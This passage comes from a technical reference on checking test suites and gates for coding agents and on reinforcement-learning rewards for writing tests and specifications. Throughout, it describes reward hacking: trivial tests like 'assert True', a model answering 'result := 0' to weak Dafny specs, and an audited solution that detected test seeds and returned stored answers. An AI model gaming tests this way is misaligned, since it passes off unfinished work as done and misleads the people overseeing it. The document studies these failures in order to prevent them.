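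| Stage | Deletions that the tests caught | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 37 of 112 | 0.330 |
| After Hill fixed four known defects | 39 of 119 | 0.328 |
| After Hill added tests for individual refusals | 112 of 119 | 0.941 |
| A later version | 143 of 143 | 1.000 |

Fixing the known defects barely changed the score. The fixes added seven refusal statements, and the tests caught the deletion of only two of them. The tests still caught 37 deletions among the original 112 statements.

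The score rose to 0.941 after the addition of 75 tests, one for each refusal the original tests had missed. Hill acknowledges that much of this gain follows from the method, since each test was designed to fail if its refusal disappeared. The score was still useful later, when Hill added new refusals without testing them. It fell to 0.925, and an automatic check requiring at least 0.940 caught the omission.

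By themselves, the 16 altered bundles caught 10 of the original 112 deletions. They could have caught at most 16, because each bundle can reveal the deletion of no more than one statement. Each check therefore needs at least one planted suite, and a boundary check with six quotas needs six, each missing a different class.

Seven times during the study, Hill's measuring tools reported success without measuring anything. One tool gave a score of 119 out of 119 because two tests were already failing on the unmodified checker, so the tests failed after every deletion and the tool counted each deletion as caught. In another case, the checker appeared to refuse all 16 altered bundles, but it had never started, and the script had counted any error as a refusal. An edit to the paper also failed silently when a command to replace some text found no match and left the old numbers in place.

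The measuring tool now continues only if the unmodified checker passes its tests and the number of refusal statements matches the declared number. Hill showed why the count check is necessary by moving four refusals into one shared function, which reduced the total from 146 to 143 and allowed a single test to account for all four.

The 0.330 comes from one author measuring their own system, so it is weak evidence of how well other teams test their checkers. The mistakes in the measuring tools are more likely to occur elsewhere, because many test scripts treat any error as a failed test.

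### Gates that accept missing work

Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for similar weaknesses in their catalogue of 69 agent workflows and found 47 defects in gates that had passed review. They call a gate vacuous if it accepts when the work is missing. One gate required a set of accounts to balance and every transaction to have a category. An empty set of accounts meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting everything. The repaired gate also requires the original transactions to still be there.

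Property tests can also pass without checking anything if their assertions are inside a loop over an empty list. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 14 such tests among the 2,811 in their own suite, including three security tests. Their first scanner missed a second form, in which the test collects offending items in a list and asserts that the list is empty. The scanner now comes with a planted vacuous test that it must flag.

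At one point, their measurements also left out 84 of 233 altered work products because the verdict was "could not run", which made the remaining results look perfect. In all 84 cases, the gate should have rejected an empty or malformed file. A team should therefore report how many cases could not run, and count missing work as a failure.

In *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, 49 assertions compared a generated table with itself. Planting a fault by changing an entry in the generator would also have exposed this problem, because all 49 would still have passed. The developers replaced the comparison with expected values written by hand, which remain a separate standard even if someone later replaces the generator.

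### Where the regress can stop

If tests need checks and the checks need planted failures, then the planted failures need checking too, and so on without end. Hill relates this to the computer scientist Ken Thompson's argument that reading a program's source code proves little if the compiler that built it has been tampered with.

The chain of checks can still end in practice, because each further check can be smaller than the one before. A test of `find` has to sample from infinitely many lists, but the `verdict` function has only three yes-or-no conditions, so a person can check all eight cases and confirm that exactly one gives "pass".

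The last and smallest step compares five verdicts with the expected ones: a rejection for each of the four planted suites and a pass for the good one. This also tests the earlier layers, because the planted suites expose a runner that passes everything and the good suite exposes one that fails everything.

These last pieces can stay the same while the agent's program and tests change, so a person's review of them remains valid. A person should also write them, so that the agent's misunderstandings don't carry over. People make mistakes too. While writing about silent failures, Jeon made another, which got past a check Jeon had built to prevent it. The planted suites should therefore run every time, and someone should occasionally change an expected verdict to confirm that the alarm works.

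The protocol still assumes that the operating system and the programming language work correctly, as nearly all software does. A larger gap is that planted failures only show that a check rejects faults of the same kind. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their gates, the gates accepted none of 171 damaged work products. They then tested the unchanged gates on new kinds of damage, such as keeping a document's headings but deleting the text beneath them, and the gates accepted 14 of 60.

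A check can also work by only a tiny margin. After the repair to Jeon's gate, separate work found that one of the detectors the gate covered was triggering by only 0.000177 percentage points. The gate's result would have been the same if the margin had been comfortable.

Planted failures also cannot reveal a missing check. The version of Hill's checker that scored 1.000 still accepted a bad bundle that an outside engineer had reported, because it did not check for that problem. Planted failures would not reveal a shared misreading either, such as overlooking the word "first" in the specification of `find`.

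## What happens when the checks become the reward

A team can run a check once on a finished test suite to accept or reject it, and a developer can use the same check to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to each problem, a program gives each answer a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Training exposes flaws in a check that a single use would probably miss. Suppose one test in 1,000 gets past a check without testing anything. A training step that samples 16 tests for each of 100 problems has about an 80% chance of including at least one such test, and training then makes tests like it more common. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, scores each answer by subtracting the average reward for all sampled answers to the same problem and dividing by the standard deviation. It therefore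 reinforces a successful test more strongly when success is rare. If one test in 16 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful test gets a score of about 3.9, compared with 1 if half the group had succeeded.

An agent that keeps revising its tests until a gate accepts them carries out a similar search on a smaller scale.

### What each check favours on its own

Each check from the earlier sections has an easy way to earn the maximum reward for a test of `find`:

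| Reward | A test that earns the maximum |
|---|---|
| Share of correct programs accepted | `assert True` |
| Share of mutants killed | `assert False` |
| Share of boundary classes reached | Draw all six classes, call `find` and assert nothing |
| Low discard rate | Search for 7 in [7] every time |

Even if a model never finds these extremes, rewarding validity alone favours easy tests, because a test like `assert find([], 5) == -1` gets the same reward as a thorough property and is less likely to contain a mistake. A useful reward has to depend on how each test performs on both correct and wrong programs.

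### Rewarding both sides

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, which trains one model to write both programs and tests and needs no reference solution. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and CURE runs every program on every test. CURE counts a program as correct if it passes all the trusted tests that come with the problem.

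Let W be the number of wrong programs and w the number of wrong programs that pass the new test. Let a be 1 if the test accepts every correct program and 0 otherwise. In simplified notation, the test's reward is:

*reward = a · W − w*

CURE's tests are single inputs with expected outputs, but the formula works for property tests too. Suppose 10 of 16 versions of `find` are correct. Of the six wrong ones, one always returns −1, three more miss some values that are present, and two return wrong indices.

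| Test of `find` | Accepts all correct programs | Wrong programs accepted | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `assert True` | Yes | 6 | 0 |
| `assert False` | No | 0 | 0 |
| The result is always −1 | No | 1 | −1 |
| A returned index must hold x | Yes | 4 | 2 |
| The full property | Yes | 0 | 6 |

Neither trivial test gains anything, and the full property earns three times as much as the agent's original one. After normalization, however, a reward of 0 still counts as a success if the rest of the group averages less than 0, as it might early in training. The formula also needs a rule for problems on which no sampled program is correct. If the code treats "accepts every correct program" as vacuously true in that case, `assert False` earns the maximum.

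The formula comes from an analysis of how well tests pick out a correct program. Let p be the chance that a test is correct, e₁ the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and e₀ the chance that it passes a wrong test. Choosing the program that passes the most tests becomes reliable, given enough tests, only if this margin is positive:

*μ = p(1 − e₁) − (1 − p)e₀*

Wang and colleagues warn that rewarding tests for accepting all correct programs leads to trivial or overly permissive tests, because this reward raises p and doesn't account for either kind of error. They tried this simpler reward for 100 training steps on a 14-billion-parameter model. Wrong programs then passed correct tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under the full reward, and passed wrong tests 14.7% of the time, compared with 9.1%. The tests became more permissive but were still far from accepting every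 program, as `assert True` would, at least over a run this short.

With the full reward, CURE raised two Qwen2.5 models' share of correct tests by an average of 37.8 percentage points and their share of correct programs by 5.3 points. It also raised accuracy by 9.0 points when the models used their own tests to choose among 16 programs, though part of that gain came from better programs. In a cleaner comparison, GPT-4o-mini wrote the programs, and choosing among them with a smaller CURE model's tests gave accuracy 5.5 points higher on average than choosing with GPT-4o-mini's own tests.

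CURE's reward is only as reliable as the trusted tests that label the programs. If none of those tests searches for the last element, a `find` that never checks it is labelled correct. A new test that catches the fault then appears to reject a correct program and loses its reward.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, avoid this by using a reference solution. Their method, Test Cases Scaling, also trains one model to write programs and tests, in two stages:

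1. A test earns 1 if the reference produces the expected output and the test isn't copied from an example in the problem.
2. The test must also make a particular wrong program fail. The model sees that program, which comes from its own recent mistakes.

For `find`, the expected result −1 on an empty list gets full marks in the first stage. In the second stage, a model given a program where `hi` starts at `len(xs) - 2` could earn the reward by searching for 0 in `[0]`.

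The stages are necessary because a weak model almost never writes a test that meets both conditions. When the researchers used the stricter reward from the start, the reward stayed near zero for many steps. They therefore switched to it once about 75% of the tests were correct, which took 200 steps for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 40 for one with 7 billion.

On the programming benchmark TACO, the larger model originally solved 14.4% of problems in one attempt, and 18.7% when it used its own tests to choose among 16 attempts. After training, it solved 24.1% and 35.4%. A model trained to imitate a fixed set of programs and fault-revealing tests solved 18.9% and 27.3%.

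An ablation that removed the second stage of training showed that tests trained only to be correct, as in the first stage, were of little help in finding wrong programs. The researchers first filtered programs with one public test per problem, then added the model's own tests. After the first stage alone, the added tests raised accuracy by 0.9 points, from 35.8% to 36.7%. After both stages, they raised it by 3.1 points, from 36.3% to 39.4%.

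In both systems, the model's programs earn rewards only from trusted tests, which prevents the self-collusion that Code-A1 was designed to avoid.

### Rewarding new kills

A reward for each mutant killed has another weakness: a model can repeat one good test and collect the reward again. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, pay only for mutants that no earlier test in the suite has killed. The model writes its tests one at a time, and each has one of three results:

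- If the test fails on the original program, it earns a penalty and the suite ends.
- If it passes but kills no new mutant, it earns a penalty that grows exponentially with the number of tests so far.
- If it kills new mutants, it earns their combined weight, with more for mutants in complex code, plus a bonus for specific assertions. The bonus has a cap so that the model can't collect it by piling up assertions.

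On HumanEval+, the system killed 74.0% of mutants with an average of 6.1 tests, while CodeRM-8B, the model it started from, killed 45.5% with 7.6. The larger Qwen3-14B killed 58.7%. Without the rule that only new kills count, the system's kill rate fell to 65.1%. Without the growing penalty, the kill rate stayed high but the average suite grew to 14.2 tests.

`find` shows where this reward can go wrong. As shown earlier, two fixed examples are enough to kill mutants A to D, though a wrong program can still pass both. After those two, the reward penalizes any further correct test. The model can then gain reward only by killing the equivalent mutant E, which `find([7, 7], 7) == 0` does. That test passes on the original binary search but rejects the other index, which the specification also allows. Zhu and colleagues filter out some equivalent mutants with simple rules, such as requiring a changed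 constant to differ from the old one, but such rules wouldn't remove E.

A reward based on wrong outputs avoids equivalent mutants, but it can still push a model towards rejecting everything. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write specifications in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification for every valid input. However, a proof doesn't show that the specification is useful. Every program meets the postcondition `ensures true`, and the precondition `requires false` excludes every input, just as `assume(False)` does in a property test.

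SpecRL's reward therefore has four parts:

*0.05 (readable) + 0.15 (compiles) + 0.30 (verifies) + 0.50 × share of wrong outputs rejected*

Each part of the reward counts only if the earlier parts succeeded. SpecRL makes the wrong outputs by asking a language model for inputs, running the program on them, and asking a language model for plausible wrong results. A specification receives no reward if it is trivially true, adds assumptions or changes the program. Without the rule against trivial specifications, `ensures true` would receive 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would receive only 0.20.

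In one example that closely resembles `find`, a function reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The dataset's specification required a matching item whenever the function returned true, but allowed it to return false for any list. This specification rejected two of eight wrong outputs. A model trained to produce specifications logically stronger than the dataset's added a requirement about the first item only. Its specification rejected five of the eight and already earned the full reward. SpecRL's model required the function to return true exactly when the list contained a match, and its specification rejected all eight.

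On the main benchmark, the largest SpecRL model rejected 24.3% of wrong outputs, compared with 18.2% before reinforcement learning and 17.6% when trained with the reward for beating the dataset's specification. In an ablation on a smaller model, removing the reward for rejecting wrong outputs lowered the share rejected from 22.2% to 19.1%. Removing the reward for verification raised it to 29.4%, but the verifier could prove fewer specifications than before training. The model trained without that reward had moved towards writing the formal equivalent of `assert False`, which rejects correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

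SpecRL treats the program's behaviour as correct, so a perfect specification of a broken `find` would describe the broken behaviour. It is therefore useful for documenting trusted code, but a poor way to find bugs in new code.

### When the verifier is right and the specification is weak

A reward can favour bad answers even if the check never makes a mistake. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs for specifications supplied with the tasks. A program earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. It also earned 0 if it changed the specification or used a known way to switch off the proof.

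The average reward on 265 validation problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. The whole training run called the verifier about 200,000 times. Tan then inspected the answers logged throughout training for five validation problems and found that they had become short and repetitive. One task was about packing cowbells into boxes, but its postcondition required only that the result be at least zero. The model answered with a single line, `result := 0`, and the verifier correctly accepted it. In another task, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, so the model called that function.

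The model did not write any of these specifications, and it followed the rules. For `find`, a postcondition that the result is at least −1 would also reward `return -1`. Five problems are too few to show how much of the 0.581 came from such shortcuts, but the examples show that the score overstated what the model had learned.

Tan responded by having Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger set of tasks for difficulty, faithfulness to the written description and how much of the solution the specification gave away. This filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. In a new run on these tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The filter also removed easy tasks, so the lower scores don't measure how much cheating it prevented. A 30-billion-parameter model, allowed up to four attempts with the verifier's error messages, later went from solving 5.4% of the held-out tasks to 31.1%.

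Similar filters matter when a model learns by imitation, because it may copy any cheating in the examples. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes VeruSyn, a set of 6.9 million Rust programs with proofs for the verifier Verus. Its anti-cheating policies require compatible specifications and forbid extra assumptions and infinite loops. A false assumption can be used to prove anything, and a function that loops forever can satisfy any condition on its result because it never returns one. These rules stop a model from changing or evading the specification, but they can't help if the specification was too weak to begin with. Tan's first run already had rules against changed specifications and false assumptions.

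### How often training environments accept wrong code

Most training for coding agents relies on ordinary tests rather than proofs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measures how easily a model can pass such tests with a wrong fix. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and the figures here are from its November revision. The audit covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each with a real bug report, a set of tests and the developers' fix.

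An attacking model was given the bug report, the tests and the start of the official fix, and tried to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran each successful patch next to the official fix and counted the task as hackable if the two behaved differently on some input. The share of hackable tasks was 22.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker and 57.8% with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (the average of three runs). Some differences may be harmless. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions, the rates were 8.2% and 21.8%.

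The increase matters because a model that improves during training also gets better at exploiting gaps in its reward. A team that tests its reward with a weak model will underestimate the gaps that a stronger model can find.

Rajan also examined 873 solutions from the data used to train an open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. All had passed their tests, but 19.4% behaved differently from the official fix on a case in the task's description. Language models reviewed these differences and judged 6.4% to 10.5% of the 873 to be wrong, depending on the review. No person labelled the cases, so these rates depend on the models' judgement. One solution detected the seeds that the tests gave to a random number generator and returned stored answers.

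Adding tests to close the gaps is hard. Of the tests that a language model wrote to block wrong patches, 61.9% also failed on the official fix, so using them as a reward would have penalized correct work. After adding a step that ran every new test on both the wrong patch and the official fix, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in that model's data.

The audit makes no claim about how much such gaps harm a trained model. It cites a preregistered experiment on small Python problems in which leaky tests made only a 0.20-point difference on held-out problems. It also cites research in which models that learned to cheat in coding environments later misbehaved more broadly. The harm probably depends on how often training rewards the shortcut and how easy the honest solution is.

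### Requiring every check

If the reward is an average, a test can make up for failing one check by doing well on others. Suppose the reward averages three shares: correct programs accepted, mutants A to D killed and boundary classes reached. A test that reaches all six classes but asserts nothing scores 100%, 0% and 100%, for an average of 67%. A second test uses the original oracle from the first section on lists of two to five different values, with x sometimes in the list. It accepts every correct program, kills only D and reaches three classes, for an average of 58%. Training on the average would therefore favour the test that asserts nothing. Multiplying the shares instead gives that test 0% and the second test 12.5%.

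The training experiments partly support this approach. CURE's formula rewards a test for rejecting wrong programs only if it accepts all the correct ones, and the second stage of Test Cases Scaling also requires both. SpecRL's ablation shows that dropping one of these requirements does damage. But none of these studies compared multiplying the checks with averaging them, and none rewarded a low discard rate or boundary coverage. A reward that requires all the checks in this reference is therefore still a proposal.

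Its main drawback is that an early attempt will usually fail at least one check and receive no reward. Test Cases Scaling solved this by training in stages. Partial credit is another option, but Tan suspected that giving 0.1 to programs that merely compiled had encouraged the model to produce standard templates.

### Keeping one check out of the reward

To detect that a model has learned to exploit its reward, a team needs a different check that never contributes to the reward. Testing the model on new problems is not enough. In the Dafny study, the validation problems were new to the model, but the same verifier scored them against equally weak specifications, so the validation score rose along with the training score.

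MIST-RL's training raised the share of mutants killed by 28.5 points over CodeRM-8B. When the researchers used the tests to choose the best of 10 programs, which the reward didn't measure, accuracy rose by only 3.1 points, from 45.7% to 48.8%. With 20 programs, the gain was 1.2 points. The tests did improve, but the practical benefit was much smaller than one would have expected from the mutation score alone.

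SpecRL's outside check gave more encouraging results. Huang and colleagues used the verifier to check whether each new specification was provably at least as strong as the dataset's. The share that passed rose from 2.9% to 5.9%, although SpecRL never rewarded passing this check. The model trained on this measure reached only 3.0%.

For `find`, a team could train on mutants from a standard tool and keep a dozen wrong programs written by people for measurement. If the tests kill more and more mutants but no more of the hand-written programs, the model is probably learning to catch the kinds of bugs the tool produces. These studies used their outside checks to report results, so they don't show whether stopping a run when such a check stops improving produces better tests. Adjusting the training after every measurement would gradually make the check less reliable, as with any reused held-out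 data.

### Renewing the mutants

If the same mutants stay in the reward throughout training, the model can learn to kill only those. CURE and Test Cases Scaling avoid this by using wrong programs the model recently wrote, so the targets change as the model improves. MIST-RL makes its mutants with six fixed kinds of edit, and SpecRL prepares all its wrong outputs before training.

No experiment isolates the benefit of renewing the mutants. Test Cases Scaling did better than imitating a fixed set of examples, but Xu and colleagues also changed the training method. A fair test would run the same reinforcement learning with fixed mutants and again with renewed ones. For SpecRL, the cost would be modest, since preparing all 58,256 wrong outputs cost about $250.

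A model can also run out of mistakes for its tests to catch. Once all 16 of its programs for a problem are correct, W is 0 in CURE's formula, and no test can earn a positive reward. The same happens if the trusted tests miss all the remaining faults. Mutants made from the specification, such as a `find` that returns −1 whenever x is only in the last position, could keep the reward useful once the model's own programs are all correct, because they don't depend on the coder making the mistake.
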